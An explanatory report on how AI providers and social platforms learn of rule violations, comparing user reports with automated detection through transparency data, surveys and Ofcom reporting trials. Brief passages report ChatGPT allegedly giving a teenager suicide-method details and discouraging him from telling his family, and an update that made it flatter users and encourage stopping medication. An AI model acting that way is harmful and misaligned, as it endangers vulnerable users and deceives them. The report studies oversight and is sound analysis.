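# User reports as a way for AI providers to detect violations of their rules

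## Who can see a violation, and how they can report it

An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, and the French company Mistral AI with Le Chat. All three publish a usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with their models, and ask the public to report violations and harmful outputs. Providers also use automated detection, in which software scans prompts and outputs for signs of a violation. Social networks have long used both methods. Whether user reports can serve the same purpose for AI models depends first on who can notice a violation.

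### What a usage policy forbids

A usage policy legally binds users because the developer writes it into its terms of service or model licence and can restrict or ban people who break it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibitions. The developers differed in what they prohibited, with 26 explicitly ruling out harassment but only seven mentioning weapons.

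OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", which would include a fake nude picture of a classmate. They also forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has similar bans and applies to anyone who submits an input to Anthropic's products, including people who use Claude inside another company's app.

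Klyman separates these rules from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model may do. Someone who asks for a phishing email breaks the usage policy. If the model writes the email, it has probably also failed to behave as its developer intended, so one chat can contain both a violation by the user and a flaw in the model.

Providers need outside help to detect violations. In its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, OpenAI admits that it "cannot predict all beneficial or abusive uses" of its technology, and it lists reports from outsiders among its means of detection, alongside classifiers and its own investigators. Providers would still need these reports if their classifiers improved, because many violations depend on facts outside the chat. A woman knows whether she agreed to have her photograph edited, but the provider can't tell from the request. Similarly, the recipient of a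 polite letter about an unpaid invoice knows whether the invoice exists, but the letter looks the same either way.

### Why a chat has so few witnesses

Anyone who sees a post on a social network can report it. A private message has no onlookers, but its recipient can report it. *Key to Kindness* (2024), a study of toxic messages, notes that far more moderation happens on public platforms than on apps such as WhatsApp, because the owners of public platforms can read the content. An AI provider's software can usually read conversations with its model too, but a chat usually has only one human in it. If that person's request broke the rules, no other person in the chat can report it.

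Some features let other people see what a user makes, such as sharing a chat by link or publishing a custom chatbot, which OpenAI calls a GPT. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that custom GPTs give ChatGPT some characteristics of an online platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that, among other things, requires hosting services to accept notices of illegal content. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of its Claude.ai service fall under the DSA. For those aspects, it describes a framework with two pillars, proactive detection and user reporting.

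### Who the witnesses are

A witness can make three kinds of report to the provider. In a self-report, a person or organisation discloses its own violation. In a report on others, someone discloses another person's violation. In a flaw report, someone discloses that the model or product itself breaks a safety, security or other policy. The table matches the likely witnesses to each kind.

| Witness | Self-report | Report on others | Flaw report |
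|---|---|---|---|
| User in the chat | Possible, at the risk of losing the account | Rare, since nobody else is there | Yes, with the whole conversation at hand |
| Target of the output | No | Yes, but often without the chat or the name of the model | Seldom; sees only the result |
| Parent or colleague | No | Yes, after seeing the chat | Yes, after seeing the chat |
| Viewer of a shared chat or public chatbot | No | Yes, with a link | Yes, with a link |
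| Business customer | Yes, about its own staff or product | Yes, about the people who use its product | Yes |
| Researcher | Sometimes, as a side effect of a flaw report | Yes, about public chatbots | Yes; the usual case |

A user who has broken the rules knows more about the violation than any other witness, including what the output was for, but has the least reason to report it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and past or repeat violations as factors in choosing a sanction, but does not mention credit for admitting a violation. A user who comes across a harmful answer by accident can report it much more easily, because doing so takes a minute or so and may improve the product. But some of the people who receive the worst answers are in no condition to report them. Klyman makes the related point that it may be reasonable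 to blame a user who spreads self-harm content maliciously, but much less reasonable to blame a vulnerable person who turned to a model for help.

The target of an output has the strongest motive to report it but very little evidence. Someone who finds a fake nude image of herself or loses money to a scam can't see the chat that produced the output, and may not know which company's model was used. Even a person who knows she is dealing with a chatbot may not know whose model it runs on, since Anthropic requires businesses to disclose that their public-facing chatbots are AI but not to name Claude.

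Parents can see a child's chat if they look at the device, but they often see it late. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, includes the death of a 16-year-old. ChatGPT allegedly gave him details of suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. Reports by relatives cannot prevent much in a case like that, because the chatbot's replies make relatives less likely to find out. Colleagues may notice misuse sooner, on a shared screen or in a document, but reporting it could damage a working relationship. Their employer can also remove one of the reporting channels, since Anthropic lets organisations on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans switch off thumbs feedback for their members.

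A stranger who opens a shared chat or a public chatbot has the link, has no obligation to the creator and risks almost nothing by reporting it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the role-play service Character.AI, describes how the researchers searched the service's chatbots and reported one with the description "pedophile". The service has a basic keyword filter for such entries, but the chatbot still appeared. However, strangers can see only what the violator chooses to share and the provider does not block. A fraudster has no reason to publish the chat in which he drafted his emails. OpenAI also states in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it may stop users from sharing a chat once its automated tools have found a problem in it.

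Business customers, meaning organisations that use a provider's model for their staff or in their own product, can see patterns across many people. A customer protects its own access to the model by reporting an abusive user, but may put that access at risk by reporting a failure of its own controls. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* require customers to promptly report any of their content that they identify as violating the usage policy. This duty covers only violations the customer has identified, so a customer that would rather not know about violations has a reason not to look for them.

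Researchers look for flaws on purpose and can gain publications, reputation and sometimes money. But a researcher who reports a successful jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) may also be admitting to a violation. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorisation. Klyman argues that strict enforcement discourages this kind of research, and cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

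### The channels

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to make a safety report by tapping the thumbs-down button under an answer, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. Anthropic also has a thumbs-down button for reporting outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. These buttons save users from having to describe where the answer is, but they also collect ordinary complaints about bad answers, which providers also use in training. People press them when they are dissatisfied, and a user who asked for a convincing phishing email and got one has little reason to do so, so the buttons mainly collect flaw reports.

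People can report others through buttons on shared material. OpenAI puts these buttons on shared chats, custom GPTs and the advertisements in ChatGPT. A viewer can report a whole GPT or only their own conversation with it. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, a viewer can report a shared chat without signing in, by describing the issue and picking a reason. ChatGPT Sites have no in-product option, and OpenAI sends people to a separate form instead. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes a report button on shared Claude chats and a standalone form for the same purpose.

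Web forms require more from the reporter. On OpenAI's *Report Content* form, the reporter gives links to the content "where available" and adds any helpful information. Someone who thinks the content is illegal should explain why in detail and, whenever possible, name the law. The reporter then attests that the report is truthful, accurate and complete. OpenAI says the reporter should receive an acknowledgement. It keeps the report confidential, but notifies the owner of the content if it acts on a policy violation. An owner who had shown the chat to only two or three people could probably guess who reported it.

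Mistral AI's form is stricter. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* lists the fields:

- a category, such as violence or terrorism
- the full URL of the content, which is mandatory
- a description of the content
- the reason why it breaks the law or the rules
- the reporter's name and email address, which are optional only for child sexual abuse material
- a country
- a statement that the information is true and complete.

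A user who reports content also gives Mistral AI the right to access that content, including prompts, to improve its services. On its *Report Content* form, the company asks anyone reporting a private chat to share it first, because an unshared chat has no link to enter.

Most of these fields come from European law. *How can I report to platforms?*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists what someone reporting illegal content to a platform must supply, including the reason, the exact location, a name and email address (with the same exception) and a statement of honest belief. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* names the company's own form as the channel for notices under Article 16, the DSA's provision on reporting illegal content. These requirements suit reports about social media posts, which have an address and an author. The target of a scam would struggle to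 meet them because she has no link to the chat, and they are awkward for a complaint about something the model itself wrote.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tried such a complaint. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin in September 2025 and got harmful answers about suicide and eating disorders from ChatGPT. They reported the 20 worst answers separately through the form, under the heading "Violence and self-harm". Two weeks later, OpenAI had replied to one report, without indicating which. The test used only one account on one day, and a missing reply does not prove that nobody read the report.

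Email reports are less structured. Anthropic has a user-safety email address and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, while Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) gives its legal department's email address as an alternative to its help centre. Anthropic also has more specialised channels, including a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that yield information on biological threats. Universal jailbreaks are techniques that consistently defeat its safeguards across many harmful queries. The help pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* also cover reporting security vulnerabilities and taking part in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws that meet published conditions. None of the three companies mentions self-reports in its instructions for these channels.

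A reporting channel is of little use if people cannot find it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined the feedback tools of 32 generative AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. Common problems were feedback options that users had trouble finding, unclear wording and little attention to what users gain from giving feedback. The study covered feedback in general. The option to report a safety problem is probably even harder to find, since in ChatGPT it is two taps behind a button that looks like a rating.

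### From violations to useful reports

Two measures describe how well witnesses report violations. The reporting rate is the share of witnesses to a violation who report it. If 50 people see a fraudulent chatbot and two report it, the rate is 4%. Precision is the share of reports that lead to a real violation. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company's reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one the reporter selected, and sometimes find none. A report in the wrong category still leads to a real violation, so precision should fall only when reviewers find no violation.

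Together with the supply of witnesses, these measures form a chain:

*useful reports = violations × share witnessed by someone willing to report × reporting rate × precision*

In this formula, "violations" has to include everything that would look like a violation to a person who saw it. The precision term removes the mistaken cases, so counting only real violations would subtract them twice. "Willing" means only that the witness has no reason to keep the matter hidden. Many willing witnesses still don't report, and the reporting rate accounts for this because it is measured here among the willing. The formula also assumes one willing witness per case, which is roughly right for chats but wrong for a popular public chatbot.

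Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chat service has 100,000 apparent violations in a month, and that a willing witness sees 2% of them, or 2,000. If 10% of those witnesses report, the provider receives 200 reports. At a precision of 40%, 80 of those reports are useful. On a social network with the same number of violations, where willing witnesses saw half of them, the same reporting rate and precision would give 2,000 useful reports.

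The example also shows the limit of what better reporting forms can achieve. If every willing witness on the chat service reported, the 80 would become 800. If no report were mistaken either, the total would reach 2,000. Redesigning the forms could not raise it further, because nobody willing to report saw the other 98,000 cases.

Flaws in the model can be easier to detect from user reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the ChatGPT update of April 2025 that made the model flatter its users and, in some cases, encourage them to stop taking medication. Complaints spread on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Nearly every user could see the problem and had nothing to hide, so even a tiny reporting rate was enough. Dai and colleagues caution that this flaw was unusually easy to notice and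 joke about. Other flaws affect only a small group of users and are less likely to be shared on social media, so the provider needs the few people affected to find and use the report button.

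## Who finds violations: users or automated systems

AI providers publish how many accounts they ban, but seldom say how they learned of the violations. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported in January for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). The company does not explain the increase or say how many bans began with a user's report. The total also includes bans for reasons other than misuse of the model, since Anthropic can ban people for breaking other terms, including its rules on which countries it serves.

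### Child-safety reports

The most detailed figures concern child sexual abuse. When US companies find abuse material, the law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with those of known abuse images. Another 2,018 (13%) came from a classifier that looks for abuse images nobody has catalogued yet.

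A further 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking and similar cases. This label doesn't indicate how Anthropic found the cases, so some may have started with a user report. The three groups add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't account for the other 254 reports. The total for the previous half-year, 5,005, counts pieces of content instead of reports, so the two totals can't be compared to show a trend.

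OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, without breaking them down by detection method. OpenAI made 75,027 in the first half of 2025. It may send several reports about the same user or image, and it also counts follow-up reports, so the number of offenders is probably lower. Automated systems probably detect most of the reported material, because OpenAI scans all images and videos that people upload to its consumer services. When a classifier flags one, a human moderator checks it before the company reports it.

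These figures are a poor guide to how other violations are found. Known abuse images are close to ideal for automated detection, since matching them requires no judgement about context. User reports are also unlikely to catch them, because other people seldom see a user's private chat.

### User reports at companion apps

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has obtained some figures that AI providers rarely publish. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers four services where people chat with AI characters. It gives the number of reports from users and other outsiders between July and September 2025 that the companies confirmed as violations of their terms.

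| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | No rule | 47 | No rule |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These counts depend partly on what each company prohibits. Chub AI's terms didn't mention pornography or self-harm, so it had no such violations to confirm. All 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers (organisations with recognised expertise in harmful content), not ordinary users. eSafety did not publish matching counts for automated detection, so these figures can't show what share of violations users found.

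### How EU reports classify user reports

The Digital Services Act should make it possible to compare what users find with what automated systems find. Companies must publish how many notices they receive under Article 16, what actions they take in response, and the median time to act. They must list these separately from moderation on their own initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the counts in spreadsheets, and the accompanying documents give no figures for notices.

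However, the law's categories don't cleanly separate users from automated systems. OpenAI defines own-initiative moderation as action that no government order or notice preceded, yet it says the category includes "both proactive and reactive enforcement". This is probably because Article 16 notices cover only allegedly illegal content. A viewer who reports a shared chat as illegal fraud is submitting a notice, but if she reports the same chat as a violation of OpenAI's usage policy, the company could classify any action it takes as own-initiative.

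OpenAI's documents are consistent with counting user reports either as own-initiative moderation or as notices. In its report for 2024, OpenAI mentioned user reports under own-initiative moderation. In the 2025 report, it describes its data on notices as showing violations alleged "by users and trusted flaggers", which suggests that it may now count some reports about its own rules as notices.

The number of notices is also hard to compare with the number of own-initiative actions, because the first counts reports and the second counts penalties. If OpenAI removes a shared chat and closes the account behind it, it records two actions for one violation. It also records warnings as suspensions.

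For the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, Anthropic says it has reported on its proactive detection systems and on the web addresses that its search provider blocks at Anthropic's direction. Even an exact count of notices for those parts could not be compared with the 11.4 million bans, because the bans come from all of Anthropic's services worldwide.

OpenAI will soon have to publish moderation reports more often. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The company has four months from then to meet additional duties, including twice-yearly moderation reports and annual independent audits, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026). The audits could help more than the extra reports if auditors check how OpenAI classifies actions that began with a user report.

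### What social platforms report

Social platforms already file such reports, and their data depend heavily on classification. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the eight largest platforms in the EU, which all used the same template for the second half of 2025. The table combines that paper's counts of actions on Article 16 notices with figures on own-initiative actions from Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*. The own-initiative figures cover violations of the platforms' own rules, and the last column gives the share of these actions that involved only automated means.

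| Platform | Own-initiative actions | Actions on notices | Notices as share of both | Own-initiative actions, automated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 95,993 | 0.04% | 85% |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 1,362 | Under 0.001% | 99% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 155,213 | 0.09% | 87% |
| YouTube | 78.2 million | 418,761 | 0.5% | 99% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 89,275 | 0.2% | 80% |
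| X | 20.9 million | 388,095 | 1.8% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 11.3 million | 2,961 | 0.03% | 78% |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 484 | 0.01% | 87% |

Users may find more violations than the tiny share they appear to find. Maynard argues that most large platforms count actions on users' complaints about house rules as the platforms' own initiative. On Facebook, about 23 million own-initiative actions did not rest on automated means alone. Meta's staff may have found some of these violations themselves and learned of others from users. The share of Facebook's actions that began with user reports could therefore be between 0.09% and about 13%. Even the upper figure assumes that Meta never labels an action as fully automated when a user's report prompted it.

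The answer can vary widely between sources even for a single service, such as Snapchat. In Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the same half-year worldwide, 6.86 million of 10.47 million enforcements (66%) followed in-app user reports. For Europe alone, the share was 76%. The EU also keeps a database in which platforms must record each moderation decision, and 72% of Snapchat's records there are actions on notices, compared with 0.03% in the company's DSA report.

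Snap's DSA report lists more own-initiative actions in the EU than its global report lists enforcements worldwide, so Snap must be counting different things in the two reports. The DSA total is also uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues give 19.8 million own-initiative actions and Maynard gives 11.3 million, perhaps because Snap issued its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) about a month after the original.

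The split between violations found by users and by automated systems is hard to compare across platforms, although the European Commission says the shared template makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions. In the EU database, X labels all its decisions as responses to other people's notifications, while TikTok labels almost all of its as its own initiative. Trujillo and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between all eight companies' reports and the database, and advise researchers to cross-check the data before comparing platforms.

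### Which violations each method finds

Snap's global report is more useful here than its DSA report, because it separates user reports from automated detection for each type of violation. These are some of the categories:

| Violation | Enforcements | Share that followed user reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 342,439 | 98% |
| Harassment and bullying | 636,975 | 98% |
| Impersonation | 2,684 | 98% |
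| Threats and violence | 197,967 | 78% |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,316,936 | 62% |
| Spam | 347,196 | 51% |
| Weapons | 324,887 | 27% |
| Drugs | 1,146,275 | 23% |
| Terrorism and violent extremism | 22,264 | 9% |

Whether a message is harassment depends on who is speaking to whom. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) gives the example of a woman who greets a close friend online with a sexual insult. The friend may take it as a joke, but the same words from a stranger, or from several people at once, can do harm. Software that reads only the words can't tell these cases apart. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives the same reason for relying on people to report bullying. Similarly, a person being impersonated knows at once that the account is fake.

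Drug and weapon sales are easier for software to detect because a dealer has to show or name the goods, which gives a classifier images or text to check for.

Some of the differences come from which detection tools companies choose to build. Snap launched a tool in late 2025 that looks for terrorism-related usernames, and automated enforcements in that category more than doubled. That increase would have lowered the share of violations found by users even if they had reported as much as before. Snap's 98% figure may also overstate how often detecting hate speech depends on user reports. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said in a report on hate speech that it took down 96.3% of the rule-breaking content it removed before any user reported it. TikTok consists largely of public videos, which its software can check as people post them.

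Fraud depends on scale, and large operations repeat themselves, which helps both automated systems and human investigators find them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. OpenAI says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. One was a criminal group, reportedly in Cambodia, using AI to streamline its work. The provider can see what many accounts have in common, which a victim of such a group cannot see from the messages she received.

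The same division should hold for AI models. Automated detection suits known images, requests for dangerous instructions and repeated patterns across accounts. It works poorly when the violation depends on facts outside the chat, such as the relationship between two people. For example, a user who asks a chatbot for a humiliating poem about a named colleague may want it for a farewell party that the colleague will enjoy, or may have been bullying the colleague for months. The colleague knows which, but the chat may contain no clue. Banning all such poems would block the harmless ones too, but a provider that allows them needs the colleague to report the bullying.

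### What a low user share can mean

Even if it were measured perfectly, the share of violations found by users would be a poor measure of how well user reports work. Suppose users find 200 violations a month and automated systems find another 200, so the user share is 50%. If the provider improves its classifiers so that they find 9,800, the user share falls to 2%, even though users still find 200.

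Speed also matters, because each violation is credited to the method that catches it first. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and put its proactive removal rate at 99.1%. Viewers might have reported many of those videos if the videos had stayed online longer. The remaining 0.9% is about 1.6 million videos, some of which TikTok's software might never have caught.

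The share of violations found by users can also rise because a company does less to find them itself. Meta moved away from proactive enforcement in 2025 and took down much less content overall, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Social Media Today found that the proportion of bullying content Meta detected before a user report dropped by 20% over three quarters. Users' share therefore rose, though they may not have reported more.

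A service can also receive few reports because nobody finds its violations. Nomi, one of the four companion services, confirmed only four outside reports in three months. It told eSafety that it did not check users' prompts for self-harm on half of its models, and that it did not check outputs for new child abuse material on half of them. Its users could not share their characters with each other, so there were few possible witnesses. The four reports could therefore mean that the service was very safe or that hardly anyone was looking for violations.

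To tell these situations apart, a provider needs to estimate what it missed. One measure is recall, the share of actual violations that a detection system catches. In the DSA reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its automated moderation, Instagram 73% and TikTok 94%. Facebook's automated systems could therefore account for most of its enforcement and still miss about half of the violations. Comparisons between platforms are risky, though. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and almost 100% for advertisements, so companies may not calculate it the same way.

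Platforms also check samples of what people view. Snap estimates that about one in 10,000 views on Snapchat involves content that breaks its rules. Such samples can reveal violations that neither users nor software reported, but only if the reviewer can recognise them. Meta's estimate for bullying includes only cases that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of the context, which leaves out many of the cases it depends on users to report. A reviewer who sampled AI chats would have the same difficulty judging the poem about a colleague.

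A provider could estimate how many violations go undetected by recording which ones both users and classifiers find. Suppose users report 200 real violations, classifiers flag 1,000, and 50 appear on both lists. The classifiers caught a quarter of what users reported. If they catch a quarter of all violations, the total is 4,000, and neither method found 2,850 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. To make this estimate, a provider would have to run its classifiers on everything users report and keep the results, even when the report came first.

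The estimate fails if classifiers do better or worse on violations that users never see than on those they report. This is a serious weakness for AI chats, because user reports include very few violations that people commit in private and want to hide.

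## How many witnesses report, and what changes the number

Most people who come across something harmful online don't report it. Estimates of the share who do range from 1% to more than a third, with the lowest from Instagram. Arturo Bejar led Facebook's engineering work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, he repeats figures he emailed to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021. In the company's surveys, 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed.

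For every 5,000 Instagram users who had a bad experience in a given week, 50 (1%) reported it, and one (2% of those who reported) got the content removed. Only the reporting rate describes how users behave, because the removal rate also depends on Instagram's rules and reviewers.

The survey measured what upset people, which includes much more than violations. Bejar's *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023), a set of company papers with his notes, breaks the results down by age. Among 13- to 15-year-olds who had at least one bad experience that week, 39% reported "negative comparison", meaning roughly that other people's posts made them feel worse about themselves. A report button is little use against negative comparison, since the person who posted may have done nothing wrong.

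The reporting rate for real violations was therefore probably higher than 1%. However, the figure counts people, not incidents. Someone who had five bad experiences and reported one still counts as having reported, so users may have reported an even smaller share of incidents. It is also unclear from Bejar's email whether the 1% came from survey answers or from Instagram's records of reports.

A rate this low would leave an AI provider with far fewer useful reports. In the hypothetical chat service described earlier, 10% of the 2,000 willing witnesses reported, producing 200 reports, of which 80 were useful. At Instagram's rate, the service would receive 20 reports, of which 8 would be useful.

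### Why other surveys find more reporting

UK surveys have found much higher rates. According to *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023), from the communications regulator Ofcom, two in ten people say they reported the last potentially harmful thing they came across. Ofcom's *Just one in six young people flag harmful content online* (2022) gives a figure of 17% for people aged 13 to 24.

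The figures for children are further apart. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) draws on a survey from late 2025, in which 12% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen harmful content reported it. Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 71% had experienced harm online, and that 36% of those had reported it.

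| Who answered | What the figure covers | Share who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram users, 2021 | Bad experiences in the past week | 1% |
| Ages 11–17, late 2025 | One type of harmful content seen in the past four weeks | 12% |
| Ages 13–24, 2022 | Potentially harmful content they see | 17% |
| Internet users, 2023 | The last potentially harmful thing they saw | About 20% |
| Ages 9–17, 2025 | Any harm they had ever experienced | 36% |

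Much of the gap between the two children's surveys may come from the period they cover. Suppose a child has a 12% chance of reporting each harmful thing she sees. After three, the chance that she has reported at least one is 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. After four, it is 40%. Ofcom's 12% would therefore produce about Internet Matters' 36% if a typical child had seen three or four harmful things in her life. Even a 1% chance per incident would produce 36% after about 44 incidents. The calculation assumes that all children are equally likely to report, though some probably report often and others never. Still, it shows that the share of people who have ever reported something is a poor guide to how likely they are to report the next violation.

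Forgetting probably raises the measured reporting rates too. People forget minor incidents sooner than upsetting ones, and they are less likely to have reported the minor ones. They recall more of the minor incidents when asked about the past week than when asked about their whole childhood. Some people may also say they reported something when they only meant to, because reporting sounds responsible.

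The reporting rate also depends on which harms a survey counts. In Internet Matters' survey, 56% of children who had come across scams had reported them, and 55% of those bullied by strangers had reported the bullying. The rate was only 23% for misinformation and 18% for unrealistic or altered images of bodies. A survey that counts many mild harms will find a lower rate than one limited to serious harms, even if the same people answer both.

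Ofcom's 12% is probably the best guide of the five to the reporting rate for violations that witnesses recognise as harmful. The survey asked about a particular kind of content within a short, recent period, although it relied on children's memories. Instagram's 1% is closer to the rate for anything people find unpleasant.

### Why people don't report

Many people see no need to report. In Ofcom's 2022 research, this was the main reason 13- to 24-year-olds gave for not reporting (29%). Another 21% thought it would make no difference, and 12% didn't know what to do or whom to inform. People may also feel that reporting is someone else's responsibility, especially when thousands of others have watched the same video.

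By late 2025, according to Ofcom, 27% of 11- to 17-year-olds who hadn't made a report said they didn't know how, the most common reason given. Yet 87% of the age group had heard of reporting tools, so some apparently know the tools exist but can't find them on a particular app. Of the children who had seen harmful content, 47% ignored it or scrolled past.

Some children used other tools instead of reporting. Internet Matters found that 82% of the children on Instagram knew how to block someone, but only 67% knew how to report. Blocking solves the problem for the person who does it but, as Bejar pointed out to Zuckerberg, it leaves the offender free to move on to other people.

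Some children also find the process off-putting. Internet Matters found that 35% thought reporting took too many steps and 31% didn't understand the categories. About four in ten agreed that platforms don't respond or take too long. These percentages are of all 1,000 children surveyed, including many who had never reported anything. Among those who had, 83% found it easy. The process may be easier than children expect, or the ones who found it hard may have given up before sending a report.

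The categories can also leave out what happened. Bejar testified that neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances. He argued that narrow categories force people to misdescribe their experience in order to report it.

Fear of discovery is harder to remove. Teenagers who spoke to Internet Matters worried that the person they reported would find out, especially if it was someone from their school. This fits the survey results, in which only 31% of children bullied by people they knew had reported it, compared with 55% of those bullied by strangers. The same fear could discourage reports of AI misuse, because a girl who finds a fake nude of herself may well suspect a classmate.

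Better replies from platforms have not yet visibly changed the number of reports. In spring 2025, before new UK child-safety rules took effect, 11% of children who had seen harmful content reported it, according to Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025). By the end of the year the figure was 12%, although the share of young reporters who heard that the service would look into their report had risen from 13% to 27%. Children who never report don't see these replies, so any effect would have to spread by word of mouth.

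### What a visible button and a prompt can do

Ofcom commissioned a randomised trial because surveys can't show whether a different design would lead more people to report. *Ofcom online trials* (Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a mock video platform tested on 2,400 UK adults in January 2022. Each participant saw six clips in random order. Three were neutral, including a recipe for vegan pancakes and a rocket landing. The other three were legal but potentially harmful: misinformation about Covid vaccines, a fight that followed racist abuse on the London Underground, and a homophobic video.

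The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the platform, with about 600 people in each:

- In the control version, the report option was in a menu behind three dots, as on many real platforms.
- The flag version had a report button next to "like" and "share", and clicking it led straight to a list of reasons.
- The prompt version had the same flag, but anyone who disliked or commented on a clip also saw a message asking whether they wanted to report it.
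- The fourth version combined the flag and the prompt with a shorter, simpler list of reasons.

After the six clips, the researchers asked everyone to report one more, which showed children fighting. The last column of the table gives the share who reported it under a suitable category, calculated from the odds in the trial report.

| Version | Reported at least one harmful clip | Reports of neutral clips | Reported the extra clip correctly |
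|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2% | 2 | 12% |
| Flag | 6% | 2 | 19% |
| Flag and prompt | 22% | 2 | 22% |
| Flag, prompt and shorter list | 21% | 12 | 48% |

Moving the button tripled the share of people who reported, and the prompt raised it to 11 times the control figure. Up to 27% of participants clicked "dislike" on a harmful clip, which is easier than reporting it. The prompt probably worked so well because it reached these people just after they had shown that something was wrong.

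Ofcom's public summary leaves out the fourth version. The shorter list made no statistically significant difference to the share of people who reported while browsing (22% vs. 21%), but it more than doubled the share who reported the extra clip correctly. A simpler list may therefore help a provider get reports to the right reviewer more than it increases the number of reports.

Knowing where the button was and having good intentions were not enough to make people report. Every participant had practised with their version of the platform beforehand, yet 98% of the control group reported nothing. When the researchers asked afterwards whether participants would report potentially harmful videos in future, the median answer was "agree".

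Ofcom says accuracy did not fall as reports increased. The prompt version fits this, with more than 200 reports of harmful clips and only two of neutral ones. But there were too few reports of neutral clips to compare the versions statistically, and Ratajczak and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the 12 in the fourth version. The task was also easier than judging borderline clips would have been, because few people would mistake a pancake recipe for a violation.

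Ofcom adds that participants may have reported more because they knew they were in an experiment and felt they ought to. The trial also lasted only one session. People who saw the prompt several times a day might get used to reporting, or learn to dismiss the prompt without reading it. Ofcom suggests saving such prompts for riskier content or more vulnerable users, such as under-18s.

### Teaching people to report

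A tutorial might teach people something they can use again, unlike a prompt, which influences one decision. Ofcom's *Boosting users' safety online* (2023) describes a second trial, with 2,862 UK participants in March 2023, on a similar mock platform. One group received no tutorial. The others saw three screens of instructions, watched a one-minute video, or practised each function in an interactive guide. The tutorials gave equal weight to all the platform's functions, such as liking, commenting and sharing, so that participants wouldn't feel that Ofcom wanted them to report.

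| Tutorial | Median time | Reported a harmful clip while browsing | Reported a clip when asked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | 41% |
| Three screens | 19 seconds | 9% | 48% |
| Video | 1 minute 18 seconds | 16% | 51% |
| Interactive | 3 minutes 18 seconds | 23% | 60% |

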